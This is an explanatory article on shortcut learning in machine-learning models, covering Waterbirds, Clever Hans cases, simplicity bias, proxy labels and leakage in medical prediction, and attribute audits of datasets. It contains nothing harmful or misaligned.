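# Data curation, feature identification and human oversight as defences against shortcut learning in AI systems

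## How models learn shortcuts and why test scores hide them

In shortcut learning, a common fault of machine-learning systems, a model gives right answers for reasons that have little to do with the task. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it fits a set of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the model should give. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at the answer. If the X-rays from the hospital with the sickest patients all carry that hospital's mark, the mark predicts illness. A model can then score well by detecting the mark, but this stops working when someone uses the model at another hospital. Developers defend against shortcut learning by curating the data, identifying the features a trained model relies on, and arranging for people to oversee the system.

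A feature here means any property of the input that a model can use. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where people use the model. A core feature is relevant to the task itself and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on shortcuts in place of core features. Researchers also discuss it under the terms "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour", which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) brings under one definition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) observes that researchers mostly cite work that uses their own community's term.

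### Waterbirds and the worst group

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to contain a known shortcut (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut instead of the bird itself, which is the core feature.

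The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of label and background. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In general, a group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut, and a group label is an annotation identifying an example's group. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any group.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a widely used image network on these pictures with the standard method, empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average error over the training examples. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Two other tasks showed the same pattern. On celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and sex as the shortcut, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group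 accuracy was 41.1%. In the other task, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" served as the shortcut. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

### The horse and the copyright tag

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements by the questioner. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

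The best-known machine counterpart also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, an older statistical model and a deep neural network, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. The researchers then used heatmaps to show which pixels had led to individual predictions. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a copyright tag that had gone unnoticed. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain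 blue padding at the edges of their pictures.

Steinmann and colleagues would class the tag as a sampling-induced shortcut, which exists only because of how someone collected the data. The link between waterbirds and water, however, also exists in nature, so a more careful collector would still find it.

### How a test set reports 98%

A useless model can still get a good test score. For example, a model might be tested on 1,000 bird pictures and look only at the background.

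| Group | Pictures | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds on water | 490 | 490 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 0 |
| Landbirds on water | 10 | 0 |
| Landbirds on land | 490 | 490 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 |

The model scores 98% overall and 0% in both small groups. A test set drawn the same way has the same proportions, so the model scores 98% there too, and a larger test set would only make that estimate more precise. Anyone choosing by test score would pick this model over one that uses only the bird and gets 97% right in every group.

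The ranking reverses when the data in use differs from the training data, which is called distribution shift. If each type of bird appears equally often over each background, the background model's accuracy falls to 50%. If the original proportions flip, it falls to 2%. The bird model stays at 97% in both cases.

Worst-group accuracy would expose the background model, but measuring it takes group labels and enough cases in the small groups. With only ten cases, a model that gets all ten right could still have a true accuracy of about 70% in that group, going by a standard 95% confidence interval. Sagawa and colleagues avoided having small groups in their test set by spreading each type of bird equally over both backgrounds, which they could do because they made the pictures. They then weighted the average accuracy back to the training proportions. Most developers split one collection at random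 into training and test data, and Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, count such splits among the reasons that shortcuts stay hidden. The validation data that developers use to choose between models has the same problem. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, it contained so few cases from small groups that the choice became unreliable.

### Why standard training favours shortcuts

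In some tasks the shortcut carries extra information. If many of the birds are blurred, the background helps identify them, and a model that minimises average error should use it. But in Waterbirds the bird alone determines the label, so a model could reach zero error without the background. Training still so often produces models that rely on the background that this needs another explanation.

Models learn shortcuts partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but networks trained on the joined images relied entirely on the digit.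 Swapping in random digits scrambled their predictions, while swapping in random photographs had no effect.

In a second experiment, on synthetic data, the simple feature was also the less accurate predictor. The researchers measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. A feature that needed one piece could predict the label 95% of the time, and features that needed six could predict it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy, although the same kind of network reached 100% without that feature. Networks may not always ignore the more complex feature, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and reports, from a spectral analysis of training, that networks can learn the photograph half.

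Networks also learn simple features first. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, collects results in which networks first fit differences between class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and later more complex statistics. Language models likewise learn word-pair patterns early. The paper acknowledges that networks may actually favour very frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data. How much of the variation in the data a feature accounts for could also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses digits whose colour matches the label 90% of the time, and colour accounts for more of the variation between these images than shape does.

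LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove what such a head start can do. Their inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts the label alone and a network has to learn the combination. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases. They train a small two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly takes a batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

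At first the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The network soon classifies most cases confidently, which leaves little error to drive further change, so the weights on the core feature stay small. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. If λ is fixed instead, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature but keeps the shortcut as well.

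More data can therefore help, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how much. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D bits per example to correct its predictions, so over N examples the total is L + N·D. The core rule becomes the cheaper one when

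N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

In the four-group example, the background is wrong in 2% of cases, and correcting these errors takes about 0.14 bits per example. Suppose that the bird rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to write down (an invented figure). It then gives a shorter total description only beyond roughly 7,000 examples, or about 2,100 if the background were wrong in 10% of cases. A stronger correlation therefore takes more data to overcome. In experiments on coloured digits, the networks' reliance shifted between features in the order that this account predicts. The account also implies an upper limit on how much data helps, because with a great deal of data, complicated cues tied to particular sources, such as banks of watermarks, can also shorten the total description, and these may fail in a new setting.

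*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that gradient descent puts weight on a shortcut even when the core feature is just as simple and predicts the label perfectly. In the paper's smallest example, cows and camels stand on grass or sand. The animal always matches the label, and the background matches it with probability p. At the start all examples have about the same error, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. This agreement is 1 for the animal and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for the background. When p is 0.98, the background's agreement is 0.96, so after one step it has nearly as much weight as the animal.

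Later steps reduce the background's share slowly, because the size of each step depends on the remaining error, and most of the error is gone. The ratio of the two weights falls like 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it means squaring the training time, from a thousand steps to a million. In this example, the leftover weight is harmless as long as the animal contributes more to the prediction than the background does, but it would matter if the animal were hard to make out. To check that neural networks behave similarly, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced dataset and duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut, even though the duplicates added no new pictures.

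Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, describe a case with far worse consequences. Each of their 1,000 training examples has 300 numbers. One is a core feature that always equals the label, one is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and has values ten times larger than the core feature's, and the other 298 are noise. A linear model trained on these examples reached 100% accuracy on the training data. It scored under 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

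This happens because, when several solutions fit the data, gradient descent tends towards the one that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights overall. The shortcut's values are large, so a small weight on it is enough to separate most examples. The shortcut is wrong for the remaining tenth, but the model can fit those by memorising their noise. Using the shortcut and memorising this noise takes less total weight than using the core feature. Memorised noise doesn't help on new examples, so accuracy there was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. Something similar probably happened in Waterbirds, where the network classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training but did badly on new ones.

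### What the training data cannot settle

A better training procedure would still need information about which feature is the shortcut, and the training data may not contain it. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this by describing two ways a set of coloured digits could have arisen.

Two different accounts of how shape, colour and label are related can produce identical data once the two halves of the data are pooled. In the first account, shape determines the label, with 25% random errors, and colour then follows the label 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label, with 15% errors, and shape then follows the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Under either account, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of the pooled cases, shape alone in 11.25%, colour alone in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. A sound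 model uses shape under the first account and colour under the second. No algorithm that works only from the pooled inputs and labels can tell which account is true, and whichever feature it uses, it will fail under one of them once conditions change.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods after cutting the shortcut's agreement with the label to 10%. Standard training scored 14.5% where shape was the core feature and 80.1% where colour was. A method that guesses the hidden halves from a first model's behaviour scored 67.2% on the shape dataset and 17.8% on the colour dataset. A method given the true halves scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Lin and colleagues also prove that, for any such pooled dataset, one can construct another process that generates the same data but has different stable features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) starts from this result, which still shapes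 current work.

Choosing the feature that predicts best does not solve this problem because, as Steinmann and colleagues point out, a shortcut can predict perfectly. If every waterbird photograph carried a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph did, the signature would be as good a predictor as the bird. Several methods improve results without group labels, but they depend on an assumption, typically that a first, carelessly trained model will rely mostly on the shortcut. The evidence on simplicity bias makes that assumption reasonable in many tasks, but it is still one that people bring to the data. Which feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the system's purpose. For someone mapping habitats from the same photographs, the background is the core feature and the bird is a distraction.

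The missing knowledge can be ordinary, such as the time or place of each example, or a person's note about what the picture shows. Data curation, feature identification and human oversight supply it at different points in a system's life. Data curation comes before training. People who know how the data arose look for things like the copyright tag, record group labels, and collect or edit examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Feature identification works on a trained model, usually before release, and guides any correction. A heatmap can show that a classifier depends on the lower left corner of a picture, but a person has to judge that the copyright tag there is irrelevant to whether the picture shows a horse.

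Human oversight includes every way people monitor, correct or stop a system. It starts when someone decides what the model should predict and continues for as long as the system is in use. Human review is a late part of oversight, in which a person checks a single output before it takes effect. In the worked example, a reviewer would find nothing to correct in 98 of every 100 outputs from the background model.

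## Checking that the target and inputs fit the decision

A model can predict its label accurately on a fair test and still be unsuitable for the decision it is meant to inform. The label may be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Doctors or officials may have acted on the cases in the data and changed the outcomes. Or the model may use an input that won't exist yet when someone needs the prediction, a fault known as leakage. Collecting more of the same data fixes none of these problems, so someone has to check whether the data fit the decision, preferably before training.

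### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

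The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions might have sent new patients with asthma home without that care. Asthma was a shortcut because it predicted survival only as long as doctors kept treating it as a reason for intensive care.

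The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of several repairs, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't read the networks to find out what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, where anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

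### Editing one curve at a time

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a generalised additive model. This type of model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads off them:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which here are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, a total of −2.2 means about 10%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the curve has two values. The most accurate version also had ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which people can read as heat maps.

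Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline is −2.2 and a patient's other features add 0.5. The total of −1.7 corresponds to a risk of about 15%. If the patient has asthma and the asthma curve subtracts 0.5, the estimate drops to 10%. A doctor who looks at that curve can set it to zero, which restores the 15%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the estimated risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the model's predictions overall.

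Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this dataset. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The curves also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

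Wang, Kale and colleagues later built GAM Changer, an editor for reshaping the curves by hand, and used it with a physician to repair the same pneumonia model (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they call a conservative edit because one could argue that asthma patients should have a higher risk than average. They also raised the curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people about 30 years younger. The age edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, but among the 28 patients it affected, the model misclassified two more survivors as deaths. The editor shows such local effects because they barely change overall accuracy.

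Experts don't always agree on what to repair. Wang and colleagues also had seven data scientists use the editor on a model that predicted whether loan applicants would repay. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans, but two of those five raised the scores anyway. One of them didn't want the model to "punish people with no debt". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards, which include an edit history and an undo function, can't rule out harmful edits.

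Whether the asthma curve needs editing depends on who uses the model. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model is correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually receive, and asthma does predict survival under that care. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

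### Predictions that change the treatment

Setting the asthma curve to zero removes a dangerous error, but it doesn't show what would happen to an asthma patient whom the hospital sent home. That requires an estimate of the patient's risk under a stated treatment, which can differ from an ordinary prediction. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses the example of Jane, a patient with raised blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model estimates her risk at 17.68% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% if she doesn't, probably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk. A doctor who read these estimates as advice would withhold the drugs. A model designed to compare treatments puts her risk at 12.79% with ten years of drugs and 17.25% without. It predicted slightly less well than the ordinary model, so a developer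 who chose by test score would have picked the model that wrongly makes the drugs look harmful.

A harmful model can even look better after release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts short survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

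In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 survive without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. Before release, the model separates a group with 40% survival from one with 70%, which gives an AUC of 0.65. Once the hospital follows the model and stops giving the first group radiotherapy, survival in that group falls to 20%. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.75 because the groups' survival rates are now further apart.

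Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the old policy treated everyone or no one and the new policy depends on a single yes-or-no feature. They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after release, the model has not changed outcomes. Conversely, a useful model can lose accuracy because doctors prevent the deaths it predicts.

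### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a proxy label is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

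The programme aimed to help patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical spending in the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. For a given number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes for the lower spending such as difficulty getting to care and lower trust in the health system.

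To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the programme's cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

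The researchers then trained three models of their own, changing only the label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

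Changing the label from spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed by less than five percentage points. All three labels would have seemed reasonable to someone who looked only at predictive performance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

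A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a medical record lists only diagnosed conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Comparing candidate labels may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applies a method called AEquity to this case and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

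### Inputs that arrive too late

Leakage occurs when an input carries information from after the moment of prediction, even though the label may be right. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict deaths in hospital using only the diagnosis codes that hospitals record for billing. On a database with 422,534 admissions, their best model had an AUC of 0.976, higher than published models that used much more of the patient record. But hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, and the strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. If a patient arrives with abdominal pain and later dies of septic shock, only the pain is on record when a prediction could still help.

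This mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 studies that used this database or its predecessor to predict an outcome within the same hospital stay. Of these, 37 used the stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, although both databases come with warnings against it.

Other leaks are harder to see. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes datasets that follow patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from admission until its onset, and follow everyone else until discharge. A long time since admission then suggests that the patient doesn't have sepsis, as does coming off a ventilator, which usually happens near discharge. An antibiotic order can also leak the answer, because it shows that a doctor already suspects an infection.

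Sometimes a model's inputs include the information used to define the label. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) criticises autism screening models whose inputs include the questionnaire answers that determine the label, so the models just reconstruct the scoring rule. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found many models that diagnose kidney disease from the laboratory values doctors use to define it. These models can automate a classification, but their high scores are not evidence that they can predict the disease early.

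An ordinary test doesn't expose leakage because the test records contain the same leaked column. Testing on later patients may not expose it either. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted future high blood pressure for leakage, even though its developers had tested it on the following year's data.

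### Why deleting a column often fails

Deleting a leaked column is the right fix if no other column carries the same information. People often try the same fix on a column that is misleading, like asthma, or sensitive, like race. The care-management algorithm had no race column, yet its scores underrated the needs of Black patients.

After a column is deleted, other columns often still contain its information. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, including whether they use an inhaler, and that asthma patients died less often because they received intensive care.

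| Asthma | Inhaler | Patients | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 180 | 9 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 3 |
| No | No | 780 | 117 |

A model trained with the asthma column predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients and 15% for everyone else. If the hospital admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, it sends all 200 asthma patients home. Without that column, the model can rely on inhaler use instead. Of the 200 inhaler users, 12 died (6%), and of the other 800 patients, 118 died (about 15%). The hospital still sends home 180 of the 200 asthma patients, and the cause is harder to find.

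Keeping the asthma column during training and editing the model afterwards works better in this example. Inhalers make no difference to the death rate once asthma is known, so an additive model trained on both columns would attribute the whole effect to asthma. An expert can then remove that effect by setting the asthma curve to zero. In real data, the asthma and inhaler curves may share the effect, so the expert also has to inspect related curves. Caruana and colleagues also warn that dropping a feature and retraining the model can change the remaining curves.

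In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that deleting a feature can also reduce accuracy, even when the feature adds no information. In a version of their smallest example, the target is 2a + 2b and the shortcut is s = a + 2b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. Training picks the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model predicts 2a and ignores b, which was 0 in training. With s, smaller weights fit the example, and the model predicts a + s, which equals the target for every a and b. If the shortcut were a − 2b instead, the model would predict 2a − 2b, and deleting s would help. Both shortcuts equal 1 in the training example, so it can't be used to tell whether deleting s would help or hurt.

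Khani and Liang ran experiments with small training sets of real data. In one, a network had to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick from a photograph and a separate column for earrings. Deleting the earrings column lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. In another experiment, they masked 17 identity words in online comments before training a model to detect toxic ones. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless comments and fell by 40 points for toxic ones.

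Deleting one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. When the lipstick model had columns for both hair colour and earrings, removing hair colour made it more sensitive to earrings, and accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. More training data can reduce the harm from deletion, however. In an experiment with pairs of digits, the difference between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew.

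*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained on a proxy label, removing an input can make its predictions of the true outcome more accurate. The main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding neighbourhood as an input improves the prediction of future arrests, but it raises the risk score of the person who is less likely to offend. This assumes that neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime.

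In general, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out a feature if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They tested this on a synthetic version of the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted spending from 150 inputs, and another used only 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details such as race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

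### Questions to settle before training

The developers and the people who will use the model should agree on what the label measures and what the decision ought to depend on. If these differ, as spending and need do, a closer label may be available. When it is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample to check which inputs help. When nobody can observe the true outcome, as with crime, they suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions to check whether the chosen inputs still help.

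The team also needs to know who acted on the cases before the outcome occurred, and by what rule. The pneumonia records showed how few asthma patients died, but explaining why took knowledge of hospital practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it potentially dangerous to ignore past treatment policy when developing a model, because the model's effect on patients depends on how that policy changes. If the model will help decide who gets a treatment, the target should be the risk if the patient gets it or the risk if they don't.

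Finally, the team should decide when the model will make its prediction and establish when each input's value becomes known. Timestamps can mislead. For example, American billing records flag some diagnoses as "present on admission", but coders add the flag after they have coded the diagnosis, so it doesn't show that the code existed when the patient arrived. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each value, and checking doubtful inputs with clinicians and the staff who manage the data. They also ask researchers to publish a short statement of where each type of input comes from and when it is available.

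## Auditing a dataset for shortcuts before training

Even when the label suits the decision and every input arrives in time, the data can still contain shortcuts. A team can look for them before training, using details about each example that the model itself may never receive. A skin photograph, for instance, may come with a record of the clinic, the camera, the year and the patient's age. Such recorded properties are attributes. An attribute can serve as a shortcut if it predicts the label and a model can work out its value from the input. An audit checks for both:

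1. List the recorded attributes, including those that describe how people collected the data.
2. Measure how much each attribute helps to predict the label.
3. Measure how well a model can read each attribute from the raw input.
4. Rank the attributes on both measures.
5. Ask a domain expert whether the top ones have a legitimate role in the task.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a version of this procedure called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) applies it to images, text and tables. The paper calls the measure in step 2 utility and the one in step 3 detectability. The audit is also useful for test data, where a strong link between an attribute and the label can hide a model's reliance on that attribute.

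### Measuring utility

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. For a label with two values, one of which has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the label is certain. Suppose 1,000 skin photographs come from two clinics, one of which specialises in cancer.

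| Clinic | Malignant | Benign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer clinic | 315 | 185 | 500 |
| General clinic | 185 | 315 | 500 |
| Both | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Half of the photographs show malignant lesions, so H(Y) is 1 bit. At either clinic the more common diagnosis has a probability of 63%, which gives an entropy of 0.951 bits. The utility of the clinic is therefore 1 − 0.951, or 0.049. Despite this low value, a model given only the clinic could get 63% of the diagnoses right instead of 50%. For the bird pictures, in which the background matched the label 98% of the time, the utility of the background would be 0.86.

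G-AUDIT also rescales the result, because an attribute with many possible values will partly match the label by chance. The rescaling would barely change the figure in this example. G-AUDIT computes utility from the labels and attributes alone, without training a model.

### Measuring detectability

A model that receives only the photograph can't use the clinic unless the photograph reveals it. To test whether it does, auditors train a separate model to predict the attribute, here the clinic, from the input. They divide the data into parts and predict the attribute in each part after training on the others, so every example has a prediction, Â, from a model that did not train on it. Detectability is MI(A;Â), the mutual information between the attribute A and its prediction, rescaled so that 1 means perfect recovery.

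This measure can be misleading when the attribute and the label are linked. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this by assigning each photograph in a set of skin images a made-up attribute value correlated with the diagnosis, without altering the images. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance because they could recognise malignant lesions and guess the attribute from the diagnosis. Controlling for the diagnosis removed the apparent detectability.

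G-AUDIT trains a separate attribute model for each label value, for example one on malignant lesions and one on benign lesions. The diagnosis is constant within each set, so it can't help the model predict the attribute.

Separating the data this way works when the label affects the input, as a disease affects a photograph. When the input affects the label, separating the data can create a link that wasn't there before. Suppose that wounds and disease both cause deaths but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease, so a model could predict wounds from signs of disease. When the input affects the label, G-AUDIT therefore trains one attribute model on all the data. If auditors don't know which affects the other, they can compute detectability both ways.

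### Skin photographs and camera traces

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a public dataset with 25,331 training photographs of skin lesions, using malignant or benign as the label. They excluded photographs with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
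| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size had the highest combination of utility and detectability. They aren't medically relevant, but they can act as proxies for the camera or the clinic. It is surprising that image size was so detectable, because the researchers had resized and cropped all the photographs to the same dimensions. Some trace of the original size must have survived, either directly or through something related to it.

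Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no measurable link with the label, so a model could not use it on its own as a shortcut. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours, for instance if the dataset contained few examples of them. Age had some utility but was hard to detect. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location on the body out of their own ranking because these attributes are medically relevant. An audit limited to patient characteristics would have missed the top three attributes in the table.

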